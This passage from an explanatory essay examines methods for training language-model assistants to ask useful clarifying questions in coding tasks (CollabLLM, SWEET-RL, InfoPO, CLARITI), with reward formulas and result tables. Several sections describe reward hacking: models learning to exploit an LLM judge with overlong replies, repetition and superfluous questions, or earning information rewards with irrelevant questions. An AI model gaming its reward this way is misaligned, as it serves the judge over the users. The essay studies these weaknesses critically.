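The CollabLLM model first asked which version of NLTK the user had, which tokeniser to use and whether the function should handle errors such as a missing file. It added that it would keep the punctuation unless told otherwise. The simulated user didn't know the version, chose basic word tokenisation, asked for simple error handling and confirmed that the punctuation could stay. The model then wrote a short function that passed all the tests.

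Wu and colleagues scored both first replies in several ways. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program because it looked more complete. The task score alone was zero for both replies, since one contained a wrong program and the other contained none. With the length penalty and the interactivity score added, the questions scored slightly higher than the program. With the multiturn-aware reward they scored much higher, especially with a window of 2 or 3.

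The example also shows that the reward is coarse. It applies to the whole reply, so training on it reinforces the question about the NLTK version along with the useful questions, even though the program didn't need the answer. The answers explain only part of the model's success. It didn't ask about lower case or stop words, two of the additions that the other model made unprompted, but avoided those mistakes by writing a plainer program.

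### From scores to training data

The training data came from simulated conversations in which GPT-4o played the assistant. At each turn, GPT-4o wrote several replies, and Wu and colleagues ranked them by their multiturn-aware reward. They labelled a high-ranking reply as chosen and a lower-ranking one as rejected. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, using the first turn of one of its simulated futures.

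For programming, this produced 500 conversations with 2,627 turns. The chosen replies had an average reward of 0.494 (standard deviation 0.62), and the rejected ones 0.207 (standard deviation 0.76). Rewards varied widely within both groups partly because some tasks are harder than others, and probably also because averaging only three simulated futures leaves noise.

Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024:

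- The supervised version imitates the chosen replies.
- The offline DPO version learns from the pairs of chosen and rejected replies.
- The PPO version starts from the supervised one. It generates its own replies, and new simulations supply their rewards.
- The online DPO version starts from the offline one. It also generates its own replies, which the simulations rank to form new pairs.

The first two versions learn from GPT-4o's replies, so part of their improvement may come from copying a stronger model. On the programming task, Wu and colleagues compared their models only with Llama without further training, with and without a special prompt. They could have isolated the reward's contribution by also comparing them with a Llama model trained on randomly selected GPT-4o replies.

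PPO and online DPO can correct the policy's own mistakes, but the task score provides little guidance here. If a policy solves about 12% of problems, all three simulated conversations will fail for at least two-thirds of its replies on average. Only the length penalty and the judge's score can distinguish those replies from one another.

The method doesn't depend on a particular training algorithm. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide for an open-source training library, combines the reward with GRPO. Its mathematics example gives accuracy and interactivity equal weight and sets the token penalty at 0.0001, a fifth of the value Wu and colleagues used for mathematics. Developers can change these weights or remove a term.

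### Results on programming tasks

The programming test, BigCodeBench-Chat, uses problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks that have detailed instructions and involve calls to many libraries. The simulated user knows the full problem and reveals it gradually. Wu and colleagues compared the trained models with the original Llama and with the same Llama prompted to ask clarifying questions and keep its replies short.

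| Model | Pass rate | Assistant's tokens per conversation | Interactivity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 1,590 | 22.0 |
| Prompted to ask | 11.0% | 1,510 | 33.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.7% | 1,350 | 42.0 |
| Offline DPO | 12.3% | 1,350 | 46.7 |
| Online DPO | 13.0% | 1,310 | 52.0 |
| PPO | 14.0% | 1,350 | 40.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved the pass rate by 18.2% relative to the prompted model. The rate rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, a gain of two percentage points, or one more solved problem in every 50. PPO did slightly better, with a gain of three points over the prompted model and 4.7 over the original.

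Wu and colleagues sampled 600 programming problems. Even if the test covered all of them, a gap of two percentage points would be 12 problems. The gap's standard error would be about 1.9 points if the two sets of results were independent, so chance could easily produce it. Testing both models on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The 4.7-point difference between PPO and the original model is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

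All the models still failed at least 86% of the problems. The results don't show how much of this failure came from missing information, because there was no test like the Full condition in the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, where Llama would have received the complete description at the start. A model with a 14% pass rate may have obtained most of the information but lacked the skill to use it, or it may have obtained very little.

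The reduction in length is clearer. The model trained with online DPO used 200 fewer tokens per conversation than the prompted model (13% fewer) and 280 fewer than the original, so asking questions did not make the assistant wordier overall. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction, and further training changed the length little. Wu and colleagues observed that the prompted model sometimes asked for unnecessary clarification.

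The method also improved results on the two other tasks, with separate training data for each. On difficult mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 12.5% for the prompted model to 16.5% with online DPO. On document editing, the BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference text, rose from 35.0 to 36.8 with online DPO and 38.5 with PPO. The model trained on programming also asked more questions in Abg-CoQA, a reading-comprehension test without code.

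### How far ahead to look

If simulating future turns is what helps, a longer window should produce better models. Wu and colleagues tested this by training models with windows of 1, 2 and 3 turns and comparing them with models rewarded only for the immediate reply. One immediate reward came from a helpfulness judge, another was the task score alone, and a third added the length penalty and interactivity score to the task score, which is the same as setting w to 0.

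*CollabLLM* found that rewards with a window generally led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than immediate rewards. Longer windows also tended to do better, but they required more computation for simulation, so *CollabLLM* used w = 2 as a compromise. The effect on the documents was small, with plotted BLEU scores between 36.0 and 37.3 for all six models. Conversation length varied more, from about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens.

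This experiment tested only document editing, so its results may not carry over to programming. An incomplete draft can still resemble the reference text and receive partial credit, so an immediate task score already provides some guidance. A clarifying question about a program gets no such credit, so looking ahead could matter more for code. The best window could also differ. With w = 2, a programming assistant that needs three rounds of questions before it writes anything would earn no task credit for the first round.

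### Rewarding interactivity with a judge

Interactivity improved far more than the pass rate. The model trained with online DPO scored 52.0 for interactivity on the programming task, compared with 33.7 for the prompted model, a relative gain of 54%. On document editing, it scored 92, twice the original model's 46. These figures are hard to interpret because interactivity was also part of the training reward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the finished models, and training that rewards whatever a language model rates as interactive should raise the scores from such a judge, whether or not users benefit.

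The judge's score also strongly affects the reward. If the three levels of the rubric become 0, 0.5 and 1, moving up one level adds as much to the reward as saving 1,000 tokens or raising the chance of a correct program by 50 percentage points. An extra question and its answer might take 80 tokens, which would subtract only 0.04. Even a question that did nothing to improve the program would raise the expected reward if it gave the assistant more than an 8% chance of moving up a level.

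Putting the table's test scores into the reward formula gives online DPO a reward roughly 0.30 higher than the prompted model's. Interactivity contributes 0.18 of this gain, shorter conversations 0.10, and the higher pass rate 0.02. Most of the measured improvement therefore comes from parts of the reward that don't depend on whether the program works. The actual training rewards could differ, since they came from a shorter window and may also count the user's words.

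The judge's interactivity score is also a poor guide to the quality of a model's programs. PPO had the highest pass rate of all the models but the lowest interactivity score of the four trained versions, lower even than the supervised fine-tuned model's.

Later work shows how models can learn to exploit the judge that rewards them. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to imitate people in conversation, with a small language model as the judge. The models learned to get higher scores by writing overlong replies, reaffirming what had already been said and asking superfluous clarifying questions. Filters and a reward for appropriate length stopped some of these exploits but led to new ones. All of them were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge not used in training.

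A separate, stronger judge is therefore a useful check, though different language models can share preferences. *CollabLLM*'s helpfulness judge rated the thorough but wrong program in the tokenising example highly, and an interactivity judge could do the same for thorough but pointless questions. Human ratings provide more independent evidence. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which also trained models on a judge's verdicts, tested the improvements with human evaluators and found that they held up.

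Many researchers still reward interaction separately from results. *CollabBench* (2026), for example, trains assistants for a cooperative housework game using a judge told to assess the quality of the interaction and ignore whether the task gets done. For a coding assistant, the simplest safeguard would be to remove the judge's score and train only on the tests and the length penalty. Wu and colleagues did not report how this compares with keeping the score for programming, and their study with 201 people involved writing documents.

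## Working out which question earned the reward (SWEET-RL and InfoPO)

SWEET-RL (2025) and InfoPO (2026) score individual replies without the simulated continuations that CollabLLM needs. SWEET-RL trains a second model, which has access to the hidden solution, to score each reply. InfoPO measures how much the user's answer changed what the assistant did next.

SWEET-RL and InfoPO both address credit assignment. Suppose an assistant asks which customer records count as duplicates, learns that those with the same e-mail address do, and then writes a program with a bug in its date handling. The program fails, so the whole conversation scores 0, and training on that score makes the good question less likely along with the bug. Conversely, a pointless question about variable names gets full credit if the program that follows is correct.

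These errors average out eventually, because useful questions turn up more often in successful conversations. But when a conversation of up to ten turns ends in a single pass or fail, this can take a very large number of conversations, and each one requires a language model to play the user.

### The ColBench programming task

Researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, released SWEET-RL with ColBench, a benchmark for assistants that work with a user over several turns. (ColBench is unrelated to CollabBench, the housework game.) It has a web-design task and a backend programming task, in which the assistant writes a Python function.

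The assistant starts with the function's signature (its name and inputs) and a vague description of the function. It can exchange up to ten rounds of messages with a simulated user before submitting its code. It succeeds only if the code passes all ten hidden tests. The benchmark has 10,000 tasks for training and 1,000 for testing.

Here the hidden specification is a finished reference program, which the simulated user can read. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reproduces the simulated user's instructions, which tell it to answer only from the hidden information, say it doesn't know if the answer isn't there, and keep to two sentences.

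These rules affect which questions are worth asking. A two-sentence reply can hardly answer six questions, so an assistant does better to ask the most important one or two and leave the rest for later rounds. The simulated user can also answer questions about details that a real customer may never have considered, as with deliberately damaged problem statements.

### A critic that can see the solution

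PPO's critic receives only the conversation, but SWEET-RL's critic also receives the reference solution. For example, if the reference program merges records by e-mail address, the critic can much more easily identify a question about the meaning of "duplicate" as a good one. The policy never receives the solution, and the finished assistant doesn't need the critic.

The critic gives each reply an advantage, a measure of how much better it is than a typical reply at that point in the conversation:

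A(o, a, c) = (1/L) × Σ log [ π_θ(a_l | o, a_<l, c) / π_ref(a_l | o, a_<l, c) ]

Here o is the conversation so far, a is the assistant's reply and c is the reference solution. The reply has L tokens, of which a_l is the l-th and a_<l are the ones before it. The critic π_θ is a language model, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training. The advantage is therefore positive if training has made the critic more likely to produce this reply given the reference solution.

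To train the critic, SWEET-RL takes two conversations about the same task, one with a better final result than the other. It adds up the advantages of the assistant's replies in each conversation and minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [sum for the better conversation − sum for the worse one])

where β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better conversation's total rises above the worse one's.

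No one labels the individual turns. Suppose two conversations about duplicates open with the same question about the input format. In one, the assistant asks which records count as duplicates and succeeds, while in the other it guesses and fails. The opening question contributes the same amount to both totals and cancels out, so the critic can reduce the loss only by changing its scores for the later turns. Over many pairs, the kinds of replies that recur in better conversations get higher advantages.

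In the second stage, the policy writes several candidate replies at each point in a conversation, and the critic ranks them by advantage. SWEET-RL picks one reply at random from the better half and one from the worse half, and trains the policy on these pairs with DPO. It doesn't have to simulate the rest of the conversation for each candidate, because the critic has already learned which replies tend to lead to a good result.

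*Le Critique* (2026) also trains a critic on privileged information (hidden from the policy), and it names SWEET-RL as the closest earlier method for language models. The critic in *Le Critique* predicts the expected final score after each token. SWEET-RL's critic learns only from comparisons between conversations, so it can rank replies but doesn't estimate the chance of success.

A critic with access to the solution may also reward lucky guesses. If the policy guesses that the e-mail address is the deciding factor, and this matches the reference program, the critic may rank the guess above a question even though the policy had no information to support it. The same guess will be wrong on other tasks and rank low there, which should limit the effect when the training set is large.

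### What SWEET-RL gained

The SWEET-RL experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, the model that CollabLLM also trained.

| Method | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained, code in a single turn | 6.9% |
| Untrained, with dialogue | 22.4% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 28.2% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Without any training, dialogue more than tripled the success rate. Rejection fine-tuning, which imitates only the successful conversations, added about 6 points. Multi-turn DPO, which compares whole conversations and makes every reply in the better one more likely, added another 6.

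Comparing SWEET-RL with multi-turn DPO gives the most direct evidence about credit assignment. Both methods learn from pairs of conversations ranked by their results, but only SWEET-RL assigns credit to individual replies. It solved 60 more of the 1,000 test tasks, an advantage of 6 percentage points. If the two sets of results were independent, that would be about 2.8 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test tasks. A second training run could still give a somewhat different result. The model trained with SWEET-RL roughly matched GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024.

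Without access to the reference solution, the critic produced a policy that solved only 31.2% of tasks, fewer than multi-turn DPO. Scoring replies one by one therefore didn't help by itself. The critic also needed access to what the user wanted, and without it, the scores seem to have added more noise than information.

The other ablation removed the division by L, the reply's length, and success fell to 3.6%, below the untrained model's single-turn result. This is probably because the score becomes a sum over tokens, so the ranking depends mostly on length. For example, a 20-token question with an average log ratio of 0.05 has a higher average than a rambling 300-token reply at 0.01, but its sum is only 1, while the rambling reply's is 3. DPO then trains the policy on rankings that have little to do with quality.

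Later work supports giving the critic the answer. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) describes agents that explore an unfamiliar function by trying inputs and then explain what it does. When the critic was not given the true function, its rewards harmed training because it could not distinguish good hypotheses and inputs from bad ones.

The same experiments also trained the agent to imitate explorations generated by a copy of the model that had access to the hidden answer, the true function. This made the agent worse than before training. A model with access to the answer has no reason to explore as one without it would, so its behaviour is a poor example. SWEET-RL avoids this problem because the policy writes all the candidate replies without seeing the solution, which affects only their ranking.

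Giving a critic the reference answers can also lead to overfitting when the set of training tasks is small. In the mathematics experiments of *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), such a critic raised training rewards faster, but accuracy on a separate competition test peaked earlier and then fell. ColBench's 10,000 training tasks probably reduce this risk, though the mathematics results don't establish how many tasks are enough.

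Like CollabLLM, SWEET-RL gives one score to a whole reply, however many questions it contains. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one critic to estimate values for both whole turns and single tokens, and combines the two in each PPO update. The paper reports that this combination improves agent performance, and it could in principle score two questions in one message separately.

### Measuring whether the answer mattered

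A critic that sees the solution is an extra model that must be trained on pairs of better and worse conversations for the same task. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no such critic. It builds on GRPO and computes each turn's score from the policy's own probabilities.

The idea is that an informative answer should change what the assistant does next. After a conversation has finished, InfoPO takes each message the assistant sent after hearing from the user and computes its probability twice. The first time, the policy sees the conversation as it happened. The second time, a placeholder, "No information found.", replaces the user's latest answer. The reward for the question is the difference:

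r = average over the tokens of the next message of [ log p(token, with the answer) − log p(token, with the placeholder) ]

Both calculations use the message the assistant wrote, so they need no new text or simulated conversation. The extra calculations made training take about 1.63 times as long on average. The wording of the placeholder mattered little, since another sentence, random tokens and a special mask token all gave average values within 6.5% of the original.

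Wang et al. (2026) had used a related reward for search agents in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*. According to Kong and colleagues, that method measures whether a turn strengthens the model's belief in the correct answer. InfoPO's turn reward doesn't need a correct answer, though its outcome reward still comes from ColBench's hidden tests.

InfoPO adds this turn reward to the usual GRPO comparison of final results. The two parts matter most in different situations. When some rollouts in a group succeed and others fail, the final results already give the policy something to learn from. When all of them fail, or all succeed, GRPO's comparison is zero for every rollout and the policy learns nothing about the task. Early in training on ColBench, this was the case for 31.3% of groups with Qwen2.5 7B and 34.5% with Qwen3 4B, the two open models that Kong and colleagues trained. InfoPO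 therefore gives its turn reward more weight when the results in a group barely differ:

total advantage = A_outcome + β × g × A_info

g = 1 / (1 + e^(s/T))

A_outcome is the rollout's final score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, s. A_info is the turn reward, standardised in the same way over all the turns in the group. The gate, g, equals 0.5 when the group's final scores are identical and shrinks as they spread out. On ColBench, β was 0.3, the temperature T was 0.5 and each group had five rollouts.

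### One turn in numbers

This example returns to the duplicates task and uses invented probabilities. The assistant asks what counts as a duplicate. The user replies that records with the same e-mail address do, and that the last one should be kept. The assistant then writes a line of code. The table treats each piece of this line as one token.

| Piece of code | Probability with the answer | Probability with the placeholder | Difference in logs |
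|---|---|---|---|
| `records.drop_duplicates(` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| `subset="email",` | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| `keep="last"` | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| `)` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The average difference, 0.62, is the question's reward. Suppose the turns in the group have an average reward of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Then A_info is (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.30 = 1.4.

Now suppose the rest of the program has a bug and all five rollouts fail. A_outcome is 0 and the gate is 0.5, so the question's total advantage is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.21. Training makes the question more likely even though the program failed, whereas standard GRPO would have left the question's probability unchanged.

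If two of the other rollouts succeed, the group's average score is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.49, so A_outcome for the failed rollout is −0.82. The gate falls to 0.27, and the question's bonus is 0.3 × 0.27 × 1.4 = 0.11. The total is −0.70, so training makes the good question less likely, though by slightly less than it would without the bonus. Kong and colleagues present InfoPO as a solution for "honorable failures", in which the assistant gets the right information and then fails to use it. With these settings, InfoPO makes such a question more likely only if the whole group does about equally badly.

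The reward would also usually be smaller than in this example. A real program might have 200 tokens. If the answer affected only two of them, by the same amounts as here, the average would be 0.012. An answer that changes most of the words in a short follow-up question can therefore earn a much larger reward than one that settles a crucial detail in a long program.

Like standard GRPO, InfoPO cannot teach a model to ask questions if none of its rollouts contains one. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs some useful interactions to start from. Their two models evidently produced such interactions, since training began without supervised examples.

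### InfoPO's results on ColBench

Kong and colleagues compared InfoPO with three other reinforcement-learning methods: UserRL, a framework for training agents that talk to users; RAGEN, which filters rollouts to keep training stable; and Search-R1, which was originally developed for search agents. The table shows the share of ColBench's programming tasks on which the code passed every hidden test.

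| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with dialogue | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| UserRL | 32.7% | 34.2% |
| RAGEN | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| Search-R1 | 35.2% | 35.5% |
| InfoPO | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| InfoPO without the gate | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| InfoPO without standardised turn rewards | 29.8% | 39.5% |
| InfoPO without the outcome reward | 34.2% (doubtful) | 28.5% |

The share of tasks solved was 7 to 8 percentage points higher with InfoPO than with the best other method. It was also slightly higher than the 40.3% that GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, solved without special training.

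These figures don't show whether InfoPO is better than SWEET-RL. Kong and colleagues did not include SWEET-RL in their comparison, and the two experiments trained different models. They also used different simulated users (GPT-4o-mini for InfoPO), so the same assistant might score differently in the two set-ups. In the InfoPO experiments, a stronger simulated user at test time raised the ColBench results slightly.

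The last row of the table shows results for training with the turn reward but without the outcome reward from the hidden tests. The Qwen2.5 figures cannot be right as printed, because they show the code passing all the tests on 34.2% of tasks but only 28.5% of tests on average, and the average can't be lower than the share of perfect results. For Qwen3, success fell from 43.9% to 28.5% without the outcome reward. Kong and colleagues conclude that seeking information is not sufficient without a reward for the task. But 28.5% is still almost twice the untrained model's 15.3%, so the turn reward alone improved results considerably on ColBench, possibly because these models often failed by not asking enough.

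Standardising the turn rewards matters because a few turns with very large values could otherwise dominate an update. Removing this step lowered Qwen2.5's success by almost 13 points, which put it below all three of the other trained methods, but lowered Qwen3's by only 4 points.

The gate's contribution is harder to interpret. Without it, InfoPO lost 6 to 7 points and was barely better than the other methods. Yet the gate varies little on ColBench. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the results of five rollouts can't spread far enough to push it below about 0.25, half its maximum. Kong and colleagues also found that performance was stable for values of β from 0.1 to 0.5, a fivefold range, and got clearly worse only at 2. It is surprising that the gate's smaller change in weight matters so much. Chance variation between training runs may explain part of the difference.

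Training also changed how the conversations unfolded. On ColBench, the InfoPO models at first used more turns, while each message became shorter. UserRL's models reduced both the number of turns and the message length from the start, and tended to commit to a solution before they had enough information. In UserGym, a set of mostly non-programming conversations that Kong and colleagues also used, the largest turn rewards gradually moved to the first few turns. The policy was learning to ask early, before building on a wrong assumption. In a sample ColBench conversation that follows this pattern, the assistant first asks whether the data is a flat dictionary or contains nested lists of dictionaries, and then writes code for the structure the user describes.

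### Is an answer that changes the program a useful one?

InfoPO rewards a question if the answer changes the assistant's next message, but it doesn't check whether the change is an improvement. For example, the assistant can earn a reward by asking what to call a variable and using the name the user suggests, even though the name doesn't affect the test results. A question can also earn a high reward if the assistant misunderstands the answer and breaks a correct function.

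The theory behind InfoPO does not rule out this possibility. Kong and colleagues prove that the expected turn reward equals the mutual information between the user's answer and the assistant's next message, a standard measure of how much one depends on the other. The proof compares the policy's behaviour after the actual answer with its average behaviour over all the answers the user might have given. In practice, InfoPO replaces this average with the placeholder and divides by the length of the message, so the equality holds only approximately.

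A second theorem states that success requires a minimum amount of this information. If the user has one of M equally likely intentions and the assistant must identify it with probability 1 − δ, the turn rewards must add up to at least

log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) measures the remaining uncertainty about whether the assistant is right. With two intentions and a 90% success rate, the minimum is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37. An assistant that ignores every answer cannot reach it. But an assistant can exceed the minimum by collecting information that has nothing to do with the user's intention, so a high total doesn't guarantee success.

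This is a general weakness of rewards for gaining information. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that throws a fair die. Each throw gives it log 6 of information, or about 1.79 on the same scale, because it cannot predict the result. An agent rewarded for information alone could keep throwing the die forever. Similarly, a coding assistant might keep asking open-ended questions that bring long, unpredictable answers.

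Kong and colleagues reply with evidence from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, where they labelled the agent's actions after the fact. Good actions earned an average turn reward of 0.380, and meaningless ones earned 0.017. But "meaningless" here covers actions such as invalid commands, empty messages and repeated questions. A new, well-phrased question about an irrelevant detail would count as good, so the comparison doesn't test the case of the variable name.

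A second analysis addresses the objection more directly. It separates targeted questions, which ask for a specific detail the task requires, such as an order number, from generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?" Of the 10% of turns with the highest rewards, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic ones. Targeted questions also had higher rewards on average (0.359 against 0.203), and they still had higher rewards when Kong and colleagues compared turns with similar response lengths.

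Without the gate, this advantage disappeared. Generic questions made up 31.2% of the highest-reward turns, almost as many as targeted ones, and earned slightly more reward on average. Conversations grew from 10.4 to 13.5 turns. Kong and colleagues therefore see the gate as the main safeguard, since it reduces the weight of the turn reward once the final results can guide the policy.

That safeguard is much weaker on ColBench. For τ²-Bench, Kong and colleagues set the gate's temperature to 0.05, so when one rollout in five succeeds, the gate drops to about 0.0003 and almost eliminates the turn reward. At ColBench's temperature of 0.5, the same success rate gives a gate of 0.31. The analysis of targeted questions also relies on a list of items the agent needs, which customer-service tasks have and most programming requests lack.

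ColBench's simulated user probably provides some protection of its own. If the assistant asks about something the reference program doesn't settle, the simulated user has to say it doesn't know. That reply means almost the same as "No information found.", so hiding it should hardly change the probability of the next message, and the question should earn almost no reward. Questions about arbitrary details that are in the reference program, such as variable names, would still get an answer and a reward.

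Other researchers have looked for evidence of a question's value in the user's reaction. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses a simulated user that attaches private notes on its strategy to each message. Its method, FACA, treats these notes as clues to how well the assistant's previous turn went. FACA performed better overall than training on final results alone. But the notes are only heuristic evidence, and it remains an open question whether FACA can trace success to a single turn or work with real users, who supply no such notes.

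## Rewarding the question instead of the finished repair (CLARITI)

SWEET-RL and InfoPO both depend on running the finished program, which is quick when the task is a single Python function with ten tests. Checking whether a question helped fix a bug in a large project takes much longer, because a coding agent must read the code, attempt a repair and run the project's tests. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) avoided these steps in *Asking What Matters*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained CLARITI, a question-writing model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward that depends only on the questions.

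CLARITI reads an underspecified GitHub issue and asks all its questions in one round. A simulated user answers them from the full issue. A separate coding agent, Seed OSS 36B, then attempts the repair using the issue and the answers. This agent is an open model that ByteDance released in 2025. It gets at most 30 steps and has the same settings in every experiment, so that differences in success reflect the questions rather than the agent's skill.

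### The cost of an outcome reward

CLARITI's training uses GRPO on 1,000 issues, with eight lists of questions for each issue. An outcome reward would therefore require 8,000 agent runs for a single pass through the issues, and each run could take up to 30 steps of thousands of tokens. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call this computationally intractable. They add that a pass or fail would not show why a list of questions helped or didn't, which is the credit-assignment problem again.

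The results would also be noisy. If one list of questions gave the agent a 40% chance of success and another gave it 30%, the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 180 runs with each list. Training can average over many issues instead, but most of the variation within a group of eight runs would still come from chance in the agent's runs.

Other researchers do use outcome rewards on repository tasks, despite the compute required. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists several systems that learn from test results to resolve issues, including SWE-Gym and DeepSWE. Those systems train the agent itself, so they need its runs anyway, whereas CLARITI would use each run only to grade a few questions. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, kept an outcome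 reward but trained on finding the functions to change, a task that takes less compute.

Masud and colleagues recommend using test results as the main reward whenever tests are available, supplemented by signals that are easier to compute. CLARITI's reward consists entirely of such signals, so its usefulness depends on how well they predict a successful repair.

### Six categories of missing information

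To decide which questions deserve a high reward, Vijayvargiya and colleagues first looked at what real issues leave out. Software experts had already rated issues from SWE-bench for missing information, on a scale from 0 to 3, and explained their ratings. The researchers sorted the explanations for 112 issues rated 2 or higher into six categories. They needed no new category when they checked a further 50 issues.

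| Category | Example of what is missing | Share of the 112 issues | Share of estimated value | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 65% | 0.340 | 1.00 |
| Implementation details | Which function to change | 37% | 0.184 | 0.60 |
| Expected behaviour | The correct output | 33% | 0.105 | 0.58 |
| External references | The content of a linked page | 15% | 0.065 | 0.23 |
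| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 12% | 0.143 | 0.42 |
| Version and environment | The version of Python | 3% | 0.163 | 0.59 |

The shares of issues come from a table in the paper, but the text swaps two of them, giving 65% for expected behaviour and 33% for error information. The five annotated examples in the appendix don't show which version is correct, since four lack expected behaviour and three lack error information.

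The discrepancy affects the argument for CLARITI's reward. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the information users most often omit is not what an agent most needs, so a model that only learns to ask about common gaps will ask the wrong questions. If the text is right, expected behaviour is the most common gap but only moderately valuable, which supports their argument. But most of the mismatch disappears if the table is right, because error information is then both the most common gap and the most valuable.

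### Estimating what each category is worth

The next step was to measure how much leaving out each category lowers an agent's performance. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, marked which categories appeared in each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. It then rewrote every issue three times, each time leaving out a different random selection of categories. On a sample of 700 rewritten issues, the agent's success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% for the complete versions.

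Most rewrites lack several categories at once, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the loss among them. A Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members:

value of category i = average over all orders of [ success with i and the categories before it − success with only the categories before it ]

Suppose an agent solves 20% of issues with neither the error message nor the expected behaviour, 35% with only the error message, 25% with only the expected behaviour, and 45% with both. The error message adds 15 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 17.5 points. The expected behaviour adds 5 or 10 points, so its value is 7.5. The two values add up to the 25-point gain from having both.

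The researchers trained three statistical models to predict success from the categories present, rather than running the agent with every combination of categories for every issue. They then calculated Shapley values for the predictions and averaged their absolute values. Error information scored highest at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour scored 0.057 and external references 0.036.

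These estimates are rough because the confidence intervals overlap across categories, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the order as a trend, not a statistically significant ranking. The estimates are also absolute values, so they don't show whether a category raises or lowers success. The three models predicted success with more than 80% accuracy, which the researchers compare with 52% for always choosing the more common result. But if the agent fails on 76.3% of the issues, always predicting failure would be 76.3% accurate. Unless the researchers balanced the sample first, the models were only slightly more accurate than that.

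The paper also gives two sets of weights. One is proportional to the Shapley values and appears in the table above as the share of estimated value. The other, in the last column, reproduces the paper's relevance scores to within 0.02, so it is probably the set behind the reported results. The difference matters most for questions about expected behaviour, which earn 58% as much as questions about the error under one set and 31% under the other.

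A later experiment produced different results about what information agents need. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) removed one kind of information at a time from 192 bug reports and tested four newer models from the DeepSeek V4 and MiMo V2.5 families. Removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered the success rate by an average of 8.0 percentage points, and the drop was significant for every model. Removing reproduction steps, environment details and miscellaneous information together lowered it by only 1.8 points, and none of these individual removals caused a significant drop.

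Every version of the bug reports in *RealSWE* described the failure, so the experiment could not measure the value of error information as a whole. It does cast doubt on the high weight given to version and environment. An agent working in a prepared container can look up the installed versions itself and can often reproduce a bug without instructions. Kim and colleagues also found that 88% of real requests to coding agents contain only a statement of the problem or feature, sometimes with miscellaneous details. When a user has already described the failure, asking about the desired behaviour may be better.

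Any such ranking also depends on how success is measured. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of models and agent software on 48 tasks whose instructions were partly missing or ambiguous. Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints, such as which files the agent may open, reduced it by only 2.1 points but reduced the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73.0 points. A question such as "May I read the credentials file?" would therefore have a low Shapley value if success were measured by a project's tests.

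### What makes a question answerable

Vijayvargiya and colleagues call a question answerable if the full issue contains the answer and the rewritten issue does not. They had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano write questions for 500 rewritten issues, used GPT-5 to judge which questions were answerable, and then looked for differences in wording.

Answerable questions more often ask for something the user can copy or observe, such as a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash). They ask for an exact value, the smallest useful example, or the result of a command the user can run. Unanswerable questions tend to be about internal workings, such as the order in which a web framework runs its components, or ask the user to speculate about what would happen after a redesign. The differences are statistically significant but small, with median effect sizes between 0.07 and 0.11 for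 the four groups of features.

### The four parts of the reward

CLARITI started as Qwen3 8B, an open model. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples taught it to ask questions, but it often asked about details the issue already stated, and it reused generic questions. GRPO then trained it with the following reward, based on verdicts from a larger model, Qwen3 32B:

non-redundancy = 1 − redundant questions / all questions

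diversity = 1 − similar questions / all questions

answerability = answerable questions / all questions

relevance = average category weight of the questions

reward = (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance) / 4

The judge evaluates the four parts in this order. For non-redundancy, it tries to answer each question from the rewritten issue alone. If the rewritten issue states that a build failed with exit code 1, a question about the exit code is redundant. The full issue contains the same fact, so without this check the model could get a perfect answerability score by asking about things it had already read.

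The diversity score discourages the model from asking the same question about every issue. A request for the user's software version, for example, is often answerable and not redundant, so the model could otherwise ask it every time. The judge compares each question with the others in the list and with recent lists for other issues, and the score falls if they are similar.

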